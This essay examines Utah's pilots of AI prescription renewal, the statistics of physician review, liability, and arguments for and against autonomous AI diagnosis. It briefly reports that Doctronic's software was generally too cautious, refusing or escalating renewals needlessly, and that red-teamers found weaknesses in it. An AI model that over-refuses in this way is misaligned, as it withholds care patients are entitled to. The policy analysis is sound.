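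Legion's terms require the rate of physician agreement with the software to exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second.

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. Originally, 250 renewals of any kind were enough, an average of little more than one for each drug on the list. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. Some drugs in a group could still get little review. Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a stronger drug against blood clots. If the groups follow those classes and 240 of the 250 renewals are for aspirin, physicians will have checked only 10 renewals for all the other drugs in the class.

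For Nolla, the news reports and the state's FAQ don't match.

| | News reports | The state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Condition for advancing | 100 patients, with no agreement rate reported | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
| Retrospective review | Daily, for about 500 patients | Weekly |
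| Later review | Weekly, on a sample | Monthly, on at least 10% of cases, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

These accounts are hard to reconcile, because 100 patients would not normally produce hundreds of first-stage cases. The FAQ may describe the office's general standard for pilots that start treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the safety protocol in Nolla's final proposal, which the parties attached as a schedule and can change only in writing. That schedule governs even where the FAQ or a reporter's summary differs from it, so Nolla may not have to meet the stricter terms that the office lists.

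On either account, the FAQ's promise that a clinician reviews diagnostic work "before it changes anyone's care" holds only for the first stage. After that, a patient may already be using the drug when a physician reviews her case. With an acne cream, a delay of a day or a week will rarely do much harm. Under a sensible rule in the FAQ, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to needing sign-off.

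### What the stages can show

If physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, because software with that rate would make no serious errors in 250 cases about 5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of cases. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

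| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 600 | 0.5% | About 500 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

The third row corresponds to Nolla's first two stages, as news reports describe them, and the fourth to Doctronic's original first two phases. The reviews in these stages could reveal that a system often makes mistakes, but there are too few of them to establish that a fatal mistake happens less than once in 10,000 cases. That would take about 30,000 reviews without a fatal mistake.

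Luck also affects agreement rates. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test. The second test would be much harder to pass by chance because it has four times as many cases and a stricter pass mark, but physicians review those cases after the prescriptions have gone out.

Sampling comes last and, as with cleared X-rays, is a weak check on rare errors. If 10 serious errors occur in 10,000 renewals, a random audit of 10% misses all of them about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Doctronic's agreement allows an audit of only 5%, which would miss them all about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, physicians would have to review about 26% of renewals. If errors were more common, at 100 in 10,000 renewals, even the 5% audit would almost certainly find at least one.

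Physicians could review cases more effectively with the same effort by concentrating on the riskiest drugs and on patients who later went to hospital. Doctronic must analyse its escalated cases every quarter, but those are the cases in which the software detected a problem. If the software makes a mistake in a case it doesn't escalate, and nobody complains, only the random sample can reveal it. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so a patient who has a stroke six months later may never appear in its figures.

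### Doctronic's early results

After about three months of use, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also analysed the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as none, minor or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found weaknesses, though the office judged them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about advantages such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

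Since the pilot was still in its first phase, a clinician had approved every renewal. The absence of serious incidents is therefore evidence about the software and clinicians working together. To learn how safe the software would be alone, the state needs to know how many of its approvals the clinicians blocked, and how dangerous those renewals would have been.

In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that it was generally too cautious. Agreement between clinicians is a good benchmark, because no system can match every reviewer when the reviewers disagree. But the slides don't give the number of cases or either agreement rate. The reviewers are described as Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians", so the company had a financial interest in results its own staff helped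 produce. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and arranged for outsiders to check the reported data.

Excess caution can make an agreement rate misleading. In a hypothetical month, the software receives 200 requests. It approves 150, and physicians agree with 146 of those approvals, or 97%. It refuses or escalates the other 50, and physicians agree with 36 of those decisions. Overall agreement is 182 out of 200, or 91%. The danger lies in the four approvals that physicians would have refused, because the 14 needless refusals or escalations mostly waste time. Neither percentage shows this difference. Doctronic's pilot agreement sensibly requires separate rates for approvals and denials.

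Doctronic had applied with evidence about a much wider task than the one the state gave its software. The company's chief executive had co-written a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

Doctronic's first term expired in October 2026. The office describes any continuation as a separate decision, and its FAQ doesn't record one. Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year. August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by 8 October, and Legion has an agreement. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals and list four possible permanent systems. One is a licence with a "digital residency", much like the one Bressman and colleagues propose.

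Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to treat patients as young as 13, and that the approach shows promise for urinary tract infections and influenza. Each of these expansions would require a change to the agreement. Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so he is helping to check a system he hopes to see expand.

### The medical board's objections

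The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended in a letter of 20 April, signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one requires someone to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, they warned, a patient could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

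The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the office replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the pilot before it began, and that the software had to ask about the things the board listed. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

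The reply was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it didn't answer the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases. The board's case also has a weakness, because it compares the software with a careful physician who reassesses the patient each time. The office points out that clinicians in many practices approve renewals from a queue after a brief look. If that is the usual alternative, software that asks every patient the full set of questions could be an improvement. The early results can't show whether it is, because they don't include a comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way.

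The board has gained influence since then. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. KSL reports that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. The office has also recruited outside advisers, including Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford.

### Access to full medical records

Critics also objected that Doctronic decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a man has collected his pills every month, but not that his kidneys are failing, that a specialist told him last week to stop taking the pills, or that a psychiatrist has diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, which matters if the pills are antidepressants.

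The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers three options:

- **A.** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it retrieves the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- **B.** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but a patient may decline both and give a reason.
- **C.** Nothing changes.

The office chose B, partly because A could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no accessible record. The office also argued that others already renew prescriptions with little information. A Utah pharmacist, for example, can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the amount last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber.

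The office then explained what was wrong with that comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember him, and an emergency doctor can examine him. Doctronic's software can do neither, and it deals with long-term illness, where changes over time matter most.

It is doubtful that Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, which is the office's main reason for thinking that B is safe enough. The list includes metformin, and the office's memorandum gives kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what a full record adds. The office also sensibly proposes requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

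A better compromise might be to apply option A to drugs whose safety depends on test results and option B to the rest. A patient without a record could still renew his hay fever tablets, but would need an appointment before renewing a blood thinner. The office's extra precautions partly achieve this. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. According to the FAQ, it has been removed, as has butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The state's slides list better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

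### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Patients harmed by one of these systems can still sue, because the agreements relax only the state's enforcement of its own professional rules. Before a company enrols anyone, the office requires it to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure itself. The state accepts no liability, and Doctronic has agreed to protect the office and the Division against claims arising from the pilot.

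For at least the first few months, however, Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office found these clauses during its May review and proposed removing the first and exempting renewals from the cap. The office's slides later listed changes to the terms that clarify liability. The state applied this lesson when it made its agreement with Nolla, which forbids any term limiting the company's liability for medical harm and required Nolla to submit its terms for review before launch.

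Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name. State senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, called the principle "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

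Doctronic's agreement gives that physician added protection, because the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the software, has no direct contact with the patient, and takes part only as the named prescriber. She could still face a lawsuit, but not the professional discipline that the AMA's supporters consider a large part of the reason for involving a physician at all. Once the pilot reaches its sampling phase, most renewals could carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it.

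## The view that no human need be required

Supporters of a fourth view think the law should not require a clinician in each case, either because the machine will soon decide better without one or because many patients have no clinician anyway. They would let Utah take the physician's name off most of Doctronic's renewals, which the state could eventually do without changing how the software decides them.

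### The argument in *JAMA*

The first reason comes from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* opinion article from August 2026 by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel, who had also co-written Bergman's licensing proposal, is a health policy expert at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care provider, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Emanuel is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

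These interests don't refute the argument. They matter because the article mostly summarises other people's studies, so readers have to rely on the authors' choice of which results to stress. The argument has four steps:

1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic illness.
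2. The gap will grow, because models keep improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, it is also better than the two together, because the physician sometimes overrides a correct decision.
4. A law that gives a physician the last word on those tasks would therefore harm patients.

Medical Economics and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describe the main studies behind the first step.

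| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning patients | Physicians' ratings of 159 simulated consultations | 97% favourable | 50% favourable |
| Diagnosis | Complex real cases, correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Choosing tests | Average cost per case in 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Treatment | Optimal recommendations for 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
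| Chronic illness | Median time to reach the right insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Some of these comparisons make the machine look better than it should. In the third row, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors would do with a difficult case. But the table also understates what current systems can do. The system in the diagnosis row was OpenAI's o3, which the company has since replaced with stronger models, and most of the studies in the review did not test reasoning models.

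### When an override does harm

Emanuel explains the counterintuitive third step in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He says that the more often the AI is right, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. In an invented example, a doctor reviews 1,000 of the AI's decisions. She corrects 60% of the wrong ones but replaces 4% of the right ones with something worse.

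| Wrong decisions by the system alone | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

Her review nearly halves the errors of a poor system but more than quadruples those of a very good one. With these habits, she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 6% of the time. She could overrule a better system less often, but she would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

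The authors cite experiments in medicine and other fields in which people worsened the results of a superior machine, and chess, where by 2017 computers alone could beat the best teams of humans and computers. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, likewise reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but cautions that such problems cover only part of clinical practice. Chess players can see the whole board and the rules settle who has won, whereas a doctor may never learn whether her diagnosis was right.

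The fourth step depends on how serious the errors are, as well as how many there are. If the 6 mistakes the doctor corrects would have been fatal, and the 40 she introduces each lead to an unnecessary blood test, most patients would want her to keep reviewing. The law could also require a physician's review without giving her the final decision. If she disagreed with the system, she might have to order another test or ask a colleague instead of imposing her own answer. The argument is therefore stronger against giving a physician unrestricted power to overrule a better system than against other kinds of review.

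The authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030. Even if they are right, this supports lifting the requirement only one task at a time, as human review of each task starts to do harm. The title of Emanuel's next article on the subject, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026), also limits the claim to some tasks.

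### What the authors concede

Emanuel and his co-authors admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations. In a few recent studies, physicians still matched or outperformed AI, for example in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with unusual features. Language models can also behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need human hands. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will also need doctors who can manage when a power cut or cyberattack disables the computers. He also said that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose people. Without that figure, it is hard to tell when a machine has become better than doctors at diagnosis in ordinary practice.

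Even success at all five tasks might not make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, notes that hospitals have often improved a measurable step in care without improving the result. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed. The tool advised clinicians, so Emanuel could reply that the trial shows little about AI working alone. But the same is true of most evidence for Emanuel's view, since few studies have let AI treat real patients alone and then tracked their health.

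### Wachter's ranking

By contrast, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that care from AI alone will become medicine's "economy class".

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often make better decisions than doctors when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts from a messy case. He objects that doctors do much besides choosing a diagnosis and a treatment, and that patients will probably go on valuing this other work. The doorman in his title comes from a familiar business story in which a hotel replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then discovers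 that he also hailed taxis, recognised guests and kept intruders out.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer, in a reply Wachter published, that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. This is a fair point about the harm of keeping physicians in charge, but it doesn't show that the physician's other work is worthless or that a machine could do it. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made much the same objection as Wachter when he wrote that medicine "is not a collection of tasks".

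However, neither Wachter's objection nor Whyte's necessarily requires a physician to approve the diagnosis. A doctor could sit with a frightened patient, explain what the system found and help him decide about treatment, without the power to change the finding. To justify requiring a physician's approval, Wachter would have to show that this other work improves the diagnosis, perhaps because patients tell a person things they would not tell a machine. He and Emanuel had both put their names to Bergman's plan for licensing autonomous systems a few months earlier. They disagree much more about which care is best than about whether AI may ever provide care alone.

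### The argument from access

Someone who accepts Wachter's ranking can still oppose a legal requirement for a physician. Those who argue from access compare the machine with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may come late or not at all. The Cicero Institute calls shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones", and treats delay in approving AI as a decision to let them continue.

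The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In 2025 AMN Healthcare, a medical staffing company, found that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days to see a physician. The World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries.

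Suppose 100 people in a rural county have the same treatable illness, and only 40 of them can see a physician in time. Physicians would correctly diagnose 90% of their patients, and software would correctly diagnose 80%. If the law requires a physician, 36 people get the right diagnosis. If the other 60 may use the software, another 48 do, for a total of 84. If everyone used the software, only 80 would. On these figures, the county does best by keeping its physicians and letting software diagnose the people they can't reach.

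The figures leave out healthy people the software would treat needlessly and sick people it would wrongly reassure, some of whom might otherwise have kept looking for a doctor. They also depend on someone having measured the 80%, which is hard to do for an open-ended mandate.

The argument also justifies less than some of its supporters want. It applies to people who can't get care, but a full licence under the Cicero bill would allow a service to practise across a whole state, including in cities with plenty of doctors. To justify its use there, supporters need the *JAMA* argument, or evidence that the software is at least as good as the local doctors.

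### The Healthy Technology Act of 2025

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, would remove one federal obstacle to autonomous care. Under current law, a pharmacy needs a licensed practitioner's order to dispense a prescription drug. The bill would allow AI to count as a practitioner on two conditions, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* sets out:

- A state statute must authorise the system to prescribe the drug in question.
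- The FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the system.

A state could meet the bill's first condition with a law covering one acne cream or hundreds of drugs. The second condition, FDA authorisation, is harder to meet. Penn LDI noted in an article on Utah's pilot that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI model. The bill would not require a clinician to approve each prescription, but it concerns only prescribing, so it would not settle whether software may make the diagnosis that leads to one.

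David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. By April 2026 it had no cosponsors and the committee had taken no action, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Analysis H.R. 206* (2025) describes a 2023 version, which set the same two conditions and did not become law.

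### What people already ask chatbots

People already describe their symptoms to general chatbots without waiting for Congress, and some of them act on the answers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* later put the number above 300 million. Both figures come from OpenAI and include people who asked about diets or insurance, so they don't show how many people seek a diagnosis.

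ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and fitness app data so the chatbot can take them into account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It suggests using the product for tasks such as understanding test results and preparing for an appointment.

That description is hard to reconcile with some of what the chatbot does. Diagnosis can include deciding what a patient should do next as well as naming a condition. OpenAI tests whether its models send people to emergency care when they should, and says they do so more than 99% of the time. If a man with chest pain stays at home because a chatbot told him it could wait, he has let it make the most important decision about his care, even if its maker did not intend that.

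Even a small error rate matters when millions of people use a chatbot for health advice. Smithsonian magazine's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can understand users' medical data* cites an OpenAI report that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If 1 in 1,000 of them had an emergency and the chatbot missed 1% of those emergencies, it would give 400 people a day the wrong advice. The chatbot's accuracy outside OpenAI's tests depends partly on how accurately people describe their symptoms.

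Nobody designed a mandate for chatbots to answer medical questions, but in practice they have one that is about as open-ended as it could be. Anyone may ask about any illness, no clinician reviews the answer, and the arrangement has no end date. The main limit is that a chatbot can only give advice, which the user may ignore, and cannot order a blood test or write a prescription. OpenAI at first put its health feature in a separate part of ChatGPT, but found that more than 70% of early users still discussed their health in the ordinary chat. A limit on scope is therefore unlikely to hold if it depends on users going to the right page.

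The Cicero Institute cites these habits in support of its bill. It says that if people will rely on medical AI whatever legislators do, they are safer with a licensed and insured service than with an unregulated app. That is a good reason to offer them a licensed service. But the bill would leave most chatbots as they are, because it exempts software that only advises patients about conditions that appear non-critical.

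### Three separate claims

"No human need be required" can mean that no clinician has to review each case, that the system may take on any medical question, or that nobody has to oversee the system. Critics often treat people who hold the first view as if they also held the other two.

| | A clinician in each case? | Limits on scope? | Oversight of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | Not for cognitive tasks at which AI alone is better | Yes, the case covers five tasks | Yes, Emanuel wants rules on safety, liability and payment first |
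| Cicero Institute | Not at the highest level of autonomy | Yes, but as wide as the company can validate | Yes, through a licence, insurance and yearly performance reports |
| Healthy Technology Act | Not for prescribing | Yes, only drugs that a state has authorised | Yes, by the FDA and the states |

All three would let a system decide without a clinician reviewing the case, but would keep some oversight. The Cicero bill comes closest to the second claim. Its summary describes "universal practice authority based on validated competency", which would let a company keep adding new kinds of work as long as it could show the system was competent at them. That would be a real limit only if the state judged the company's evidence strictly.

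A state's law can also provide for oversight but make it hard to use. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) examines version 2.1 of the Cicero bill, from September. This version keeps the two-thirds vote for new restrictions, bars other licensing boards from restricting reliance on the services, and caps some damages while a company is in its trial period. These terms would make it hard for the state to limit all such systems before one harmed somebody. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither state passed them.

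Doubts about human review don't commit anyone to the fourth view either. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that a reviewing clinician is not a reliable failsafe, and that relying on one shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Someone could accept both claims and conclude that developers must test more before release, whether or not a clinician stays involved.

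The first claim makes the third harder to defend, because if no clinician checks each case, someone else has to look for the system's mistakes. With general chatbots, this work has largely fallen to the companies themselves and to patients who sue. Fierce Healthcare reports that a man in Florida has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators have found it safe.

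## Does the system have the expertise that a wide mandate presupposes?

An open-ended mandate such as "find out what is wrong" covers any illness a patient might have, so the system must be competent at questions nobody listed. It must also recognise when a question is beyond it and refer the patient to someone else. IDx-DR needs far less of either ability because its mandate sets its limits in advance.

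Medical knowledge and the ability to recognize when to refer a case don't always go together. A doctor who knows little but refers promptly is slow and expensive, though fairly safe. One who knows a great deal but never refers does well until she meets a disease she has never heard of, which she then treats as confidently as a familiar one. Researchers have tested machines' medical knowledge much more than their ability to recognize when to refer.

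### The argument for full deference

Suppose a GP knows that a system diagnoses coughs better than she does. Joseph Raz's work, mainly on legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski's extension of it to belief supply an argument that she should adopt the system's answer outright. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to machines. If one source is right more often than another, a person who always follows the better source will end up with more true beliefs than someone who mixes the two. On this view, which philosophers call preemption, the GP should let the system's answer replace her own reasons rather than add it to them.

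An example with invented numbers shows why mixing a GP's judgments with those of a more accurate system reduces accuracy. The system and the GP each judge whether 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The system is right 90% of the time and the GP 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 340 patients, and the system is right about 270 of those. If the GP always adopts the system's answer, 900 patients get the right diagnosis. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, only 800 do. Emanuel's case against letting physicians override the system rests on similar arithmetic.

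But her disagreements need not be random. Perhaps in 20 of the 340 she knows something that the system doesn't, and she is right in 15 of those 20. Overruling the system only in those 20 would raise the total from 900 to 910. If she overrates her extra knowledge and is right in only 8 of them, the total falls to 896. The argument for full deference is strongest for people who can't tell which of their disagreements are likely to be right.

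### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange accepts that some AI systems may count as authorities but thinks that full deference to them is a mistake, for three reasons:

- No authority knows everything. A machine's good record tempts users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, when it may never have had access to it.
- People can get stuck trusting a bad source. A human expert may give herself away by hesitating or contradicting herself, and Lange thinks machines offer fewer such signs.
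- A doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing left to reason with.

The first objection holds up best in medicine. The second is weaker there than in politics or religion, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis often gets worse and comes back. The third applies more to image-reading software than to current language models, which can give reasons for a diagnosis when asked, although those may not be the reasons that produced it.

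Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the machine's output is one reason among others, usually a weighty one. The user defers to the machine by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | Example with the coughing man |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | He has one lung, and the developers tested only people with two |
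| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The clinic has noticed that the system misses tuberculosis in people with HIV |
| A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees | A chest physician thinks the film looks suspicious |
| The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider | His GP knows something about his family |

The two views differ on the case in the last row. The system reads the man's record, asks him about his symptoms, concludes that a virus caused the cough and recommends waiting a fortnight. His GP also treats his brother, who shares his flat and started tuberculosis treatment last week, but the system doesn't have this information. Under full deference, she sets it aside and the man goes home to wait. On Lange's view, she orders a sputum test that day, or tells the system about the brother and asks again. If it still recommends waiting once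 it has that fact, the fourth condition no longer applies, and she should defer unless one of the others does.

Zagzebski's supporters can reply that the system's record is based on the facts it usually receives, and nobody has shown that it beats a GP who knows a further fact that changes the odds. It was therefore never the authority on this question, and full deference didn't apply. This reply is reasonable, but it brings the two views close together. They still differ on how readily a doctor may decide that she has found an exception. Lange's fourth condition is lenient on this point, because a doctor who overrides many correct decisions could say each time that the machine had plausibly missed something.

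Somebody has to check all four conditions. In the example, the GP did. Without a clinician, the system would have to flag that a fact might be missing, or the patient would have to realise that his brother's illness mattered. A narrow mandate can include some of the conditions as hard stops, but this is much harder with a wide mandate, because nobody knows in advance what the question will be. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard for deference, and that narrow tools for medical images come closest.

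### Reliability without an explanation

Alex John London's lithium example suggests that a proven record can justify reliance on a machine that nobody can explain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't follow the process. For software, the signs of reliability include tests against known results, stable answers when the inputs change slightly, a history of successful use and the expert knowledge that went into building it. Lange cites them to support his view that trust should depend on reliability.

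This is a good answer to Kerasidou and Kerasidou's demand for explanation, but it applies only to tasks on which the software has been tested. Grading ten thousand retinas correctly shows only that software is reliable at grading retinas. Durán and Jongsma also think that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself entitle a physician to act on it, since ethical questions remain.

An open-ended mandate can still be tested in principle, without listing the questions in advance. Researchers could check the system's answers for a random sample of the patients who would use it, just as pollsters survey a sample of a country's people. But the sample would have to resemble those patients, and the best-known tests have used quite different material.

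### Difficult cases in a simulation

Microsoft has the most striking evidence of competence at unlisted questions. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published its tests of MAI-DxO, a system that works out a diagnosis step by step, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The method appears in detail in the preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*:

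1. The case opens with two or three sentences about a patient.
2. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the three likeliest diagnoses, the second picks tests that would separate them, the third argues against the favourite, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work.
3. The panel asks a question, orders tests or commits itself to a diagnosis.
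4. A second model holds the full case file and reveals only what the panel asks for. If the file lacks a test result, this model makes up a plausible one.
5. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked early about hand sanitiser and confirmed with a blood test that the patient had drunk it, at a cost of $795.

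EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them because they are hard and instructive. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80%, against 47% for physicians.

The size of the machine's lead depends on what help the physicians had. For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly without search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues sensibly banned these because a search could have turned up the published answers. For the paper in *Science*, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. They still worked alone, and Microsoft did not test specialists.

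A GP would normally refer these patients, so 83% against 36% compares the machine with someone who would rarely make the final diagnosis. That is the wrong comparison for a teaching hospital in Boston, but a more suitable one for Bergman's rural health centre, where a specialist may be hours away.

Much of the performance comes from the underlying model. The figures in the table come from *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report.

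| Model | Complex cases, model alone | Complex cases, with MAI-DxO | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% | Little difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Nearly 87% | About 85% either way |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Nearly 69% | No figure given |

General models are therefore already good at this kind of puzzle without a special panel, which supports those who expect wide competence to arrive soon. But the complex cases don't test two abilities that a wide mandate needs. Every patient was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease in a healthy person, which matters because most people with a cough have nothing dangerous. The rules also let the system ask, test or diagnose, but not refer, so the scores don't measure whether it can recognise a case that is too hard for it.

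### Emergency records and a real clinic

Other researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, the real charts of 76 people seen at a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage, when staff decide who needs care first, and admission to hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, a gap of about nine patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that it "works for making diagnoses in the real world".

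That conclusion is a little strong for 76 charts, though newer models would probably do better still. The model read notes written by staff, who had already looked at each patient, decided which complaints mattered and taken their blood pressure. A system with a wide mandate and no clinician would have to gather those facts itself.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes medical histories, questioned 98 patients of a primary care clinic while physicians watched every chat. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set beforehand, but corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent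 company paid for it.

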